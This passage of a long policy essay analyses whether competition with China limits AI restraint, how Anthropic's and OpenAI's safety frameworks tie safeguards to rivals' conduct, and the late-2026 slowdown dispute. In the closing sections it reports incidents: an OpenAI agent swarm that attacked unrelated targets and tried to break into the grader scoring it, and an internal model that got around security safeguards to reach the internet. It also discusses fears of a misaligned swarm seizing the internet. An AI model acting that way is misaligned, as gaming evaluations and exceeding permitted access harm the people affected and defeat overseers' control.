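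The case against a pause is much stronger when the pause is long and complete. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts". ChinaTalk's own numbers partly support him. A country that would be 13 to 14 months behind without help could reach today's American level on its own in about that time, if its computing power kept growing at the usual rate. It would get there sooner by learning from existing models, and could then move ahead. Amodei thinks that Chinese projects in the lead would take alignment risks that American companies avoid, and might gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

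Two of Amodei's aims also conflict. He wants a wide lead, which he hopes to protect by stopping distillation, and he wants room to slow down. Anthropic reports that its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses last, the American lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would depend less on American models.

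The link could also break if AI comes to do most AI research, as the dominance doctrine assumes. The leader might then lose more ground during a pause than the length of the pause suggests. A follower whose models could improve themselves would also no longer depend on the leader, although some Chinese researchers doubt that companies relying on distillation will have the infrastructure for self-improvement.

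### What China wants

In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers and the country's AI industry as a whole were "running several different AI races", concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world. But he added that DeepSeek, Alibaba and some other companies also talked about achieving AGI. A few months earlier, Astral Codex Ten had gone further and argued that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not accept being one to two years behind.

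But a government that badly wanted superintelligence and could not get enough chips might also make its models efficient, use them widely and build up its own chip industry, as China is doing. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to shortages of computing power and capital. Beijing's actions once it has enough chips will be better evidence of what it wants.

Some Chinese companies took up the goal after seeing Americans succeed. A source told AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

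Evidence of Chinese ambition grew in 2026. Epoch AI saw signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that China might push harder for AGI. In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI division from distilling other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it difficult to truly surpass the leaders. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind for now in exchange for independence, although he reportedly also wanted to avoid angering the White House. A co-founder of Zhipu predicted that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos by the end of the year.

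None of this shows that the Chinese government would keep developing AI at the same pace regardless of what the United States did. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan recalls that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and worked through the first approvals. Although the regulators' main concern has been political content, the government was willing to delay its own companies when they were already behind. Sheehan thinks it is equipped to respond smoothly to a new threat such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

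### What outsiders can and cannot check

China is close behind the United States, if "close" means roughly half a year on most broad tests, but it has not caught up. Those who expect it to overtake soon often cite other advantages, most of which Qian finds unconvincing. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese chipmaking could narrow the gap over a decade, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

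The claim that restraint would make the United States lose its lead over China is false for safety rules that impose little burden, doubtful for a delay of a few months, and probably true for a complete American stop lasting well over a year. An official who opposes a 30-day review therefore can't rely on the same argument about China as one who opposes an indefinite pause.

Outsiders cannot tell which models each side is keeping private, how much distillation goes undetected or what Chinese leaders would do if American companies slowed down. Anthropic's recent delay of its next training run is too short to reveal any of this. Chinese observers may not believe in a slowdown anyway. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi quotes, said that "no company will actually slow down". A slowdown would still hold Chinese companies back by leaving them fewer American models to copy, but Beijing would have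 little reason to slow down deliberately in return if it didn't believe the American slowdown was real.

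## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

AI companies know little more about each other's intentions than governments do. A developer can try a competitor's products, but it sees almost nothing of the competitor's unreleased models or internal precautions. Some frontier developers have nevertheless put competitor clauses in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they require. A competitor clause makes the company's own safeguards or pauses depend on what rivals do. Such a clause is easier to examine than a speech because readers can check what evidence the company needs, who judges it and what changes as a result.

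### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build those safeguards in time, it would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

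Anthropic gave up that commitment in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, attributes the change to a collective action problem, since no single developer can make AI safe for everyone. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue without strong ones, the least careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

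This argument combines the replacement excuse with the claim that a developer must be at the frontier to make AI safe. It works if careless rivals are close enough to take the lead and the influence a careful company would lose by pausing matters more than the safety it would gain. Anthropic withdrew an existing commitment because it forecast a situation that it admits "has not yet arisen" but considers likely enough to prepare for.

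Changing the rule early has some merit, because a company that waits for a crisis will have to rewrite its policy under commercial pressure, when few people will believe its reasons. But Anthropic could have kept the commitment and listed the evidence that would release the company from it, as OpenAI had done ten months earlier.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving personal views, an Anthropic employee pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. The employee conceded that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Still, Anthropic can now go ahead without the safeguards the old policy required, whereas before it would have had to revise the policy first, which would have drawn attention to the decision.

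Anthropic rewrote the policy just as the old rule was close to applying. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had mitigated the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a rule that was about to apply, or it may have learned from trying to apply the rule that nobody could reliably measure whether a model had crossed the threshold.

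Some promises still hold whatever rivals do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against people with basic technical training using its models to make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises much less. It plans ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, alignment tests and published reports, which may reduce the risk, but it does not promise to stop if it cannot make the argument.

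### When Anthropic still promises to wait

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' behavior creates an obligation for Anthropic:

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
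| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

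The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for its research and still fall below the threshold.

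Anthropic does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and nobody knows how careful that competitor is. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all about to reach the threshold. Two rivals publish convincing evidence of their precautions, and the third publishes nothing. Anthropic has no obligation to wait, because it is not clearly ahead and cannot show that every competitor is careful, even though the two rivals that published evidence might have been willing to wait with it.

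In April 2026, Anthropic added wording to make clear that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. It says it would strongly consider doing so even outside the listed situations.

Anthropic must also explain openly when it uses rivals' behavior as a justification, which few who use the replacement excuse have to do. A marginal risk analysis is an argument that a company's own systems add relatively little to the danger that other companies' systems already pose. If Anthropic relies on one while the industry's overall risk is high, it must use its regular Risk Report to compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally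 approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too.

These rules may soon matter. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon reach its threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, though it had not found that any current model had passed it. It also acknowledged that it had not always noticed accelerations immediately. On November 19, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing") reported, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of the policy. If that part concerns automated research,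 Anthropic may already have to decide whether it is in the lead and how careful its competitors are.

### OpenAI's permission to lower its safeguards

By contrast, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place unless it can show that a rival has changed the situation. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it opens up a new kind of threat. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

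The competitor clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it meets three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
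2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

Under these conditions, OpenAI could lower its safeguards substantially and still meet its duty to remain more protective than a careless rival. For example, if protection were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the rival at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3.

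Most of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI's judgment of the overall risk. Another model may add little risk if anyone can already download an equally dangerous one. But if the rival's model is expensive or has few users, offering the same capability in a more popular product could add a lot. The framework does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk, and several companies could each make a change that seemed too small to matter, even though the changes were dangerous together.

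A less conspicuous provision lets OpenAI take rivals into account without meeting these conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. It assesses this risk by reviewing those models and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not say how a higher baseline should affect the decision. The committee could respond with extra caution, or it could conclude that weaker safeguards are good enough because the danger already exists. In the second case, OpenAI would not have to confirm anything rigorously or announce that it had lowered a requirement.

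*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, the competitor clause matters less than it seems, because OpenAI can call a weak safeguard sufficient without citing a rival.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, has no competitor clause like the one in its Preparedness Framework. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy it without further safeguards, even if a rival has been reckless. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework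 covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could therefore use its competitor clause and still be unable to release the model, although the company itself makes the first assessment of whether a risk is acceptable.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its decision to adopt the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That wording is looser than OpenAI's clause and has none of its three conditions.

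The most serious threshold in Meta's February 2025 framework depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a competitor already offers a model that can do the same thing, Meta's model arguably does not meet that threshold, so Meta can go ahead without making an exception to its rules.

If a company compares its model with the tools available in a fixed year, a rival's later release cannot make a dangerous model seem ordinary by that measure. OpenAI compares how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon with how much the tools available in 2021 would help. For new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing a model with the best AI available in 2023.

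### A rival with unclear safeguards

Suppose a rival, R, releases a model that can do the work of an AI company's entire research staff. R says the model is well protected but publishes no test results. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a similar model almost ready, and neither has finished the safeguards it wants.

Both companies could test R's product, try to get around its protections and read what R publishes, but they could not see how R monitors the model internally or which employees can use it without restrictions. For a model that automates AI research, those precautions may matter more than the ones customers encounter.

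At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and makes the final decision on risk with the chief executive, unless marginal risk plays a major role. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Neither company has to ask a rival for its account or have an outsider determine what the rival did.

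| What the companies know about R | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| R's safeguards are strong, as are those of every other competitor at this level | Must match or exceed them, delaying if necessary | Must meet its own requirements |
| R's safeguards are unclear | Has no obligation to delay, but may choose to | Cannot use the competitor clause, but may count R's model as part of the baseline risk |
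| R's safeguards are definitely weak | Has no obligation to delay, but may choose to | May lower its safeguards if it meets the three conditions |

Anthropic must hold back only if it has good evidence about its rivals, while OpenAI may relax only if it has such evidence. OpenAI's rule therefore protects better against mistaken suspicion. A company with a valuable model ready for release has a motive to judge its rivals too harshly, as the traders in the vaccine markets did.

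Anthropic's policy can also be stricter than OpenAI's. Suppose instead that rival R's model helps people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and that tests confirm anyone can get around its protections. Anthropic's promise to maintain its own protections would still apply. OpenAI could lower its safeguards if it met the three conditions, though it would have trouble arguing that a second unprotected model added no meaningful risk.

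### The dispute over Anthropic's change

The simplest criticism is that Anthropic broke a promise. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the rewrite in a list of the company's questionable decisions, which Zvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin wrote that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions in the other direction, including delaying the model Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled several of them.

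Amodei's list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself when it could make more money by going ahead. But a binding promise is most useful when a company would rather go ahead, and past restraint is an uncertain guide to what the company will do then.

The best reply to the charge of promise-breaking is that Anthropic might not have kept the promise anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than maintain commitments it will not follow. It credits the new Risk Reports with increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. But if the original commitment would have failed when it was needed, the employees, customers and legislators who relied on it never had the protection they expected, and they have reason to discount the commitments that remain.

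GovAI also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic's theory of its own influence makes this more plausible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices put pressure on the others. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. If competitors follow Anthropic's practices that closely, they will probably also notice when it drops one.

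Amodei thinks that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for one that is behind. If so, a developer that paused and lost its lead would lose only some of its influence over safety, which is a real loss but a smaller one than Anthropic's collective-action argument suggests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi adds that Anthropic's effort to lead encourages others to race toward superintelligence. Anthropic could answer that they would race anyway, but the more that is true, the less credit it can take for influencing them.

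Another problem is that the company judges its own case. Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, whether its rivals are careful and whether going ahead is worth the risk, but it profits from going ahead and so may gain from finding a rival careless. It can reply that nobody else has better information yet, and that approval by the board and the trust, with outside review in some cases, provides a check. The company itself says the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations would probably be to have third parties judge every developer's safety arguments, but no such system exists yet.

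### Effects so far

Competition changed Anthropic's written policy, since the company gives it as the reason for dropping the commitment. The effect on the safety of any particular model is much less clear. To demonstrate one, an outsider would have to show that Anthropic trained or released a model under the new policy that the old policy would have prevented. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies mainly on claims about the company's own models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, rather than on the claim that competitors were worse. In November, Anthropic also delayed training its next model so that it could work on safety, though no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

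OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of its competitor clause. A limited search found no such acknowledgment, which is some evidence that the company has not used the clause. It could still have taken rivals into account through its assessment of baseline risk, which would not have led to an announcement.

OpenAI had an obvious incentive to use the clause in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. It did not cite any rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to do less. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also paused two weeks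 of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI released the model on September 3 as its first with Critical cyber capability, and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

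These decisions don't show how OpenAI would use the clause. It requires a rival with a comparably dangerous system and worse safeguards, and OpenAI may not have had such a rival. OpenAI would be more tempted to use the clause if one appeared and took customers from it.

The episode also shows that a company can soften a rule without blaming anyone else. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused only the activities that fell short of its new controls. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed that the model was Critical, or that the new controls were the safeguards the framework required. Either argument may be right, but OpenAI chose the interpretation itself and was soon rewriting the framework, and the new version may drop the competitor clause.

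Even if OpenAI never uses the clause, a rival that expects it to relax its safeguards in response has less to gain by cutting corners first. But if one side misreads the other, the clause can lead both to keep weakening their safeguards, as can the strategy of opening with Safe and then copying the rival in the laboratory race. Companies also see much less of each other's conduct than the players did. A clause like OpenAI's could deter carelessness only if rivals believe that OpenAI can tell a weak safeguard from an undisclosed one.

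OpenAI has since asked for common rules instead. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* ("OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it"), it wants leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Shared thresholds would remove much of the need for competitor clauses, as long as someone other than a competitor checks whether each company has met them.

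## The slowdown dispute of late 2026

OpenAI appealed for common rules late in a dispute that began in July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents it was running hacked Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Also in July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

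On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic capabilities. He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post, which had 172 million views by then. Coxon added that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, partly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of AI-related human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered the risk manageable, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó que frenar* (2026).

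Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience at a Breitbart event that if China pulled away from the United States on AI, "then nothing else would matter", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

### The essay and the replies

In his September 12 essay, Amodei proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that an extra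 year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would give embedded evaluators from outside the company continuing, employee-like access, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, for which he wanted an antitrust waiver. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

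Amodei, who made the most prominent case for slowing down, also wrote that he did not want China to accelerate while the United States braked. He wrote that he shared Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, which was also a premise of the case against slowing down. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic CEO籲AI放緩發展，惟美國須保持優勢* (2026) ("Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown, but US must keep its advantage") lists the measures he wanted in return for a slowdown, including a ban on selling China advanced chips and a crackdown on unauthorized distillation.

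Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Hassabis expressed support, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That is a much weaker restraint, because a company that withholds its best model from customers can still use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wanted to slow.

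Trump rejected the idea on September 13, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were bringing up "things that won't happen". House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that companies were free to slow down but that Congress could not impose a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Amodei had not asked for one. In an NBC interview the same day, Johnson was more sympathetic to strict regulation, as long as it did not smother innovation.

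Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that it mattered whether "the good guys or the bad guys" had the technology, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*. He also urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability, which he said they were requesting in return for slowing down. That misdescribed Amodei's essay, which had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between competitors. Bessent did have some reason to suspect the industry. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

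### Competing accounts of motive

Few of the main participants accepted their opponents' stated reasons. The Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. There was evidence that the essay was meant to contain the country, since Amodei openly wanted to deny China chips. Two months earlier, Anthropic had urged tighter export controls to extend the American lead, according to Seth's (2026) *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

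But containment does not explain why Anthropic would let outsiders inspect its own work or ask for limits on American companies. Such limits might slow China by leaving it fewer models to copy, but that would be a roundabout way to hold back a rival. The containment reading also suits Beijing, which had rejected a slowdown and could now treat the request as hostile.

David Sacks saw the proposal as regulatory capture, in which companies steer regulation to their own benefit, in this case through rules that would burden newer competitors. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in October 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). His view therefore did not come from studying the new proposal, though it could still be correct. He also argued that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging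 cyberattack, and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the warnings a hoax. Trump found the executives suspicious because regulation would ruin them, while Sacks thought they were insincere because it would help them. If both a benefit and a loss count as signs of bad faith, any proposal from an AI company would look insincere.

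Other observers pointed to Anthropic's coming share sale, for which it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus with US regulators. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a tension between warning about the race and raising money to compete in it. A warning that AI could soon take over the internet is an unusual way to advertise, but it does signal to investors that the technology is powerful and its seller careful. Albergotti judged Clark and Amodei's concern to be sincere. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom he quotes, also thought Anthropic's employees were sincere, but considered the company hypocritical because its own work on AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

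Amodei's account of the industry flattered Anthropic. On CBS, he accused much of the sector of hiding the technology's dangers but exempted his company. Coxon, who had just left, had written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon may have had motives of his own, but a commercial motive is less likely because he gave up a job to say this.

The search for hidden motives extended to the public's views in late September, when Johnson called opposition to new data centers a "Chinese psyop". According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*, X had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only about 200 of them had posted material that could shape the American debate on AI and energy. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that month, 55 percent of Americans supported slowing AI development, a level of support that 200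 accounts seem unlikely to have produced.

### The same questions for both sides

Calls for restraint can also be self-justifying narratives. Amodei defends his company's continued work on dangerous technology by saying that the work is careful and that authoritarian states would otherwise develop the technology first. His account should be judged by the same three questions as Trump's.

Both men were right that the United States was ahead of China, but Bauschard objects that Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei did not explain how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, or why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide it. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter needs the same explanation. Amodei had better evidence for the danger from AI itself, because a swarm had already attacked real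 targets. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months was a personal estimate, but Trump gave no evidence for saying that such things won't happen.

Whether restraint would leave anyone worse off depends on how much of it there is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead, which supports Amodei's moderate proposals against Johnson's objection. Johnson has a stronger case against a long moratorium. Slowing down could also delay cures, which matters to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people will die because of a long delay, and he has to show that the reduction in risk is worth those deaths.

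The last question is whether the argument justifies the particular decision. Trump's government had banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks in June, out of fear that people could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It evidently thought the country could spare two of its best models for that long, so competition with China can't be a sufficient reason to reject every short delay. Amodei's measures, meanwhile, may be too small for the danger he describes. Limits that set Anthropic itself back would be better evidence that he believes his own warning than chip controls are.

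### What governments and companies did

The Trump administration kept its rhetoric but accepted some precautions. Bessent met China's vice premier He Lifeng for 12 hours on September 20. They discussed a channel for AI incidents, including those caused by rogue agents, according to the Greek news site Reporter. The president had said that accidents of this kind would not happen. In early October, Bessent was still criticizing "alarmism" but conceded that greater cooperation with China was desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026).

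On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories, including Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. None of these limits the speed of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had indicated that he agreed with Amodei's call, attended but did not sign. At the same event, Trump said that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"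 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

OpenAI said that in September it had paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. The pause hurt OpenAI competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

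On November 30, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

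He called six weeks "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. How substantial it is depends on the comparison:

| Six weeks compared with | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The extra time that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk | 1 to 2 years | 6 to 12% |
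| The usual upper limit of the lead over Chinese models | 6 to 12 months | 12 to 23% |
| The gap between American companies, if "a few months" means three | 3 months | 46% |

The delay is large only relative to Anthropic's American competitors. It could hardly cost the United States its lead while OpenAI and Google carried on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at that speed would bring about 77 percent more progress than the year before.

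The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by less than six weeks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged Anthropic's smaller-scale research would make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. The delay also changes little if another company reaches those capabilities first. But if the reassigned employees find a better way to align the next model, the delay could improve safety more than the extra time alone would.

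Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety, security and alignment research are exempt, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check the delay either, since Anthropic's own documents are the only source for the original date and the new one.

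The same critic found an earlier mention of the delay in Anthropic's October 26 prospectus, which listed among the risks to investors a recent decision to put off pretraining for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so this is fairly good evidence that the delay was real. It also weakens the idea that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity after its shares began trading on November 19. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay.

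Altman and Brockman replied within hours, asking for common rules and proposing limits on how far superintelligent systems could surpass human intelligence. Reports of their essay mention no matching delay in training. Anthropic's sales also continued. It had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu had kept releasing models, and new government safeguards published on September 14 were not meant to slow them.

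### How far the race argument limited restraint

The race argument did not stop two leading American companies from voluntarily pausing or delaying training within three months, one of them without an incident forcing it to. The argument may have helped stop legislation, since Trump and Johnson both cited China when they rejected new limits. But members of Congress also disagreed about who should regulate AI and how, and the House went into recess on September 17 until after the November elections. Congress might therefore have passed nothing even without Chinese competition.

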